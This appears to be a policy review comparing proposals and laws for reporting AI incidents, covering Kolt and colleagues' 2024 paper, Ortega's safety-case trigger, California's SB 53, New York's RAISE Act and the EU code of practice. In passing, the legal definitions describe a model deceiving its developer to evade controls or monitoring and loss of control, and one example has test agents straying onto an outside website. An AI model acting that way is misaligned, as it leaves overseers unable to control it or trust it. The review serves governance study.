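Hoffmann also found that harm so far has been only weakly related to a model's capability, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This supports CSET's choice to cover every sector, because a law limited to the most advanced developers would miss most of the cases she studied. But her evidence comes from systems already in use, mostly ones that attracted press attention, so it cannot show how much danger developers find in unreleased models.

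## Kolt, Anderljung and co-authors on reporting from inside AI developers (2024)

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities they find in tests. CSET's template, published nine months later, would apparently not require this. Kolt and colleagues deal only with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They want these companies to report nearly everything that bears on safety, including plans for models that do not exist yet.

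The ten authors came from Google DeepMind, universities such as Toronto and Oxford, and policy institutes including the Centre for the Governance of AI and CSET. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would send reports. That may be why the paper discusses companies' reasons for not taking part at such length.

The paper describes a voluntary route, in which developers commit to reporting, and a regulatory route, in which the law requires them to report. Kolt and colleagues do not choose between them. Both cover near misses, but only the regulatory route is mandatory.

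### What developers would report, and to whom

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database record tangible harm from systems already in use. Kolt and colleagues want earlier information, because regulators react late without it. They cite the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models.

| Category | What developers report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
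| Development and deployment | Methods, data and computing power for current and upcoming training runs; capabilities; current and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests before and after release; harmful incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards, screening of staff and customers, and cases in which these procedures failed | Government, other developers and independent experts |

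CSET treats incidents, near misses and hazards differently, but Kolt, Anderljung and co-authors would send reports of all three to the same recipients. A developer would therefore report a failed safety test without having to decide whether it was an event or only a condition. However, the paper, like CSET's brief, sets no minimum severity for near misses, which it mentions only briefly, at the end of a list of serious harms.

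The line between information that only government should see and information that can be shared more widely is also not always clear. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a capability, which only officials should see, and a safeguard, which competitors should see too. They don't define the line, but they give examples in two appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

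Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This gives companies a reason to join and prevents those that don't from benefiting from others' reports. But if a company discovered a trick that gets most chatbots to explain how to culture a pathogen, a competitor outside the scheme would not receive the warning, even though the public has just as much interest in that competitor fixing its model. Kolt and colleagues also don't say how much a company has to contribute, so a developer could send a few harmless reports and read everyone else's.

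Independent experts from universities and civil society would see roughly the same safety information as the developers and advise officials on what to ask for.

### The cryptographic weaknesses and the other test events

The cybersecurity appendix lists abilities that a developer should report if a model shows evidence of them, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, writing malware, self-replication and the "compromise of cryptographic systems or protocols". The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 closely fit the last of these, although the list is more than two years older. The models were unreleased and nothing had gone wrong, but the proposal covers such cases too.

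The evidence would also go to other developers and outside experts. That might have helped here, since each company found weaknesses separately and a report from one could have alerted the other. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the companies are withholding their methods from the public, presumably because of that risk. A workable rule would probably let competitors know that a model can find such weaknesses without telling them how. Kolt and colleagues suggest something similar, that developers might disclose dangerous capabilities to only some government agencies, but they do not extend the idea to competitors.

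If the agents that strayed from Trajectory Labs' test onto Epoch AI's website ran on a frontier model, the episode would count as a near miss. The results of outside safety evaluations are reportable in any case. But the model's developer would have to make the report, and it would first have to learn from Trajectory Labs what had happened.

The proposal probably does not cover the death of the Belgian man or the car at the stop sign. Death is first on the list of harms, but Chai Research was probably not a frontier developer, and a driverless car does not run on a frontier model as the paper uses the term.

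### Why developers might not report

The objection about trade secrets is the easiest to answer. Kolt and colleagues describe "differential disclosure", under which competitors would learn how somebody misused a model, but not its architecture, training methods or data. This works well for incident reports but less well for safeguards, because a good safeguard can be a trade secret.

A developer's reputation is harder to protect. Trusted officials would see the developer's name on potentially damaging reports, while competitors and outside experts would see the reports without it. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may still be able to identify the developer from the tests it ran. With so few frontier developers, this could easily be true of most reports. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report about a model with a striking new ability would narrow the source to a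 handful of companies.

A duty to disclose test results exposes companies to lawsuits and may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues propose to remedy this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. They would base it on environmental and financial regulation, but they discuss it in only two sentences. They do not say whether somebody injured by a model could still sue, or whether the rule would protect a company that reported a danger and then released the model unchanged.

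Even with full legal immunity, developers would still have a reason to avoid testing, because a test that finds a dangerous capability may delay a launch, which costs money.

The European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies weaker protection than a safe harbour. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it is not yet clear whether this position will hold in practice.

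If reporting is voluntary, developers may also wait for their competitors to go first. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. They don't say how large the deposit would be or who would judge good faith.

One objection to reporting dangerous capabilities is that the reports would be dangerous if they leaked. The proposed safeguard is to send them securely, and only to recipients who can protect and understand them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need significant time and talent to build this capacity, so the objection still applies to any agency that lacks it.

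Kolt, Anderljung and co-authors propose legal penalties for false or incomplete reports, and independent auditors to help detect such reports. An auditor can compare a report with the company's test logs, but it is much harder to detect that the company chose not to run a test.

The paper's biggest gap is that Kolt and colleagues raise the question of when reports should be due but don't answer it. A deadline could run from a model's release or from when the model crosses a threshold of capability or risk, a point they say may be harder to define. If a developer finds a danger halfway through training, the choice could move the deadline by months.

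### Ortega's alternative: events that weaken a safety claim

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a more definite trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that case, within 24 hours of discovering it.

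Suppose the company has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is now in doubt, so the company must report the event even if the attack causes no outage.

Ortega prefers this to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. An AI company's on-call staff may know too little about water plants or power grids to judge what is plausible, but they can compare an event with something the company wrote in advance.

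The proposal also draws on industries that already require reports of harmless events. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified the regulator that a secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill. These rules work because the regulator has listed the conditions that must be reported. No such list exists yet for AI, and Ortega would in effect have each company write its own.

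That creates an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government body review each case before release to make sure it contains broad claims, such as the absence of an unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega leaves it to later research to determine how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

The scheme covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not cover the cryptographic weaknesses. Ortega notes that companies could in principle also write such cases for models they use internally. If they did, the reporting period could start when a test result contradicted the case, which would provide the deadline that Kolt, Anderljung and their co-authors left open.

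### What the law now requires

Kolt and colleagues named President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act as two regimes that could implement their proposal. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials might find a dangerous capability that way, but voluntary access does not oblige a developer to report one.

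#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as the revoked order. It obliges developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
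- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that California requires companies to report even when it causes no harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, single this out as an exception, because both California and the EU mostly require reports only after harm occurs. This requirement covers unreleased models, and the state's form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour is excluded, so companies need not fear testing for it. The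 exclusion also leaves out much of the information that Kolt, Anderljung and their co-authors wanted.

California does not require a developer to report the theft of an unreleased model if nobody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues quote broader wording that also covers property damage, but it comes from the statute's whistleblower protections. They argue that waiting for harm makes little sense because a developer can see that its model has been stolen but not what the thief does with it. They cite international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox immediately, and would require the same for stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

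New York's RAISE Act has the same four definitions. The governor signed the current version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A company therefore cannot delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a concession that legislators won from the governor, who had proposed California's terms. In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

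Dangerous test results reach the two states more slowly. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. This is the closest either state comes to the 2024 proposal. But summaries can leave out a great deal, and neither law provides for sharing the confidential ones with other developers.

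Neither law contains a safe harbour, although both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

#### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the deadlines. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. Companies may show compliance without following the code, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*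 (2025).

A company that signs the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Even a single death must be reported, whereas California generally requires a report only if the death results from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control.

The code lists the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company might still dispute that it must report a theft, because the Act's definition of a serious incident prevails over the code and, as Gomez and colleagues read it, generally requires harm. The counterargument would be that losing a model worth billions is serious harm to property.

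The code defines near misses but sets no deadline specific to them. Before releasing a model, each company must write a Model Report explaining to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, why the model's risks are acceptable. If a near miss seriously undermines that explanation, the company must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and share the new version within five business days of approving it.

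The Model Report must also contain all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with samples of the model's outputs. Because the code commits companies to run such tests, it addresses the worry that disclosure deters testing, and does so more directly than a safe harbour would.

| Event inside a developer that harms nobody | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
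|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test for this, and shows increased catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Possible update to the Model Report |
| A thief copies the model's weights | No report | No report | Report within five days, though a company might dispute this |
| Another kind of near miss | No report | No report | Possible update to the Model Report |
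| Tests reveal a dangerous capability | Public summary at release; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally quarterly | As in California | Full results, normally by release |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under any of these laws to report the cryptographic weaknesses promptly. California might have received a brief mention in a quarterly summary if the companies had assessed the internal use of those models as a possible source of catastrophe. The AI Office would normally receive the relevant test results by the time the models went on sale in Europe. If the companies never release the models there, the code sets no date for sending the results.
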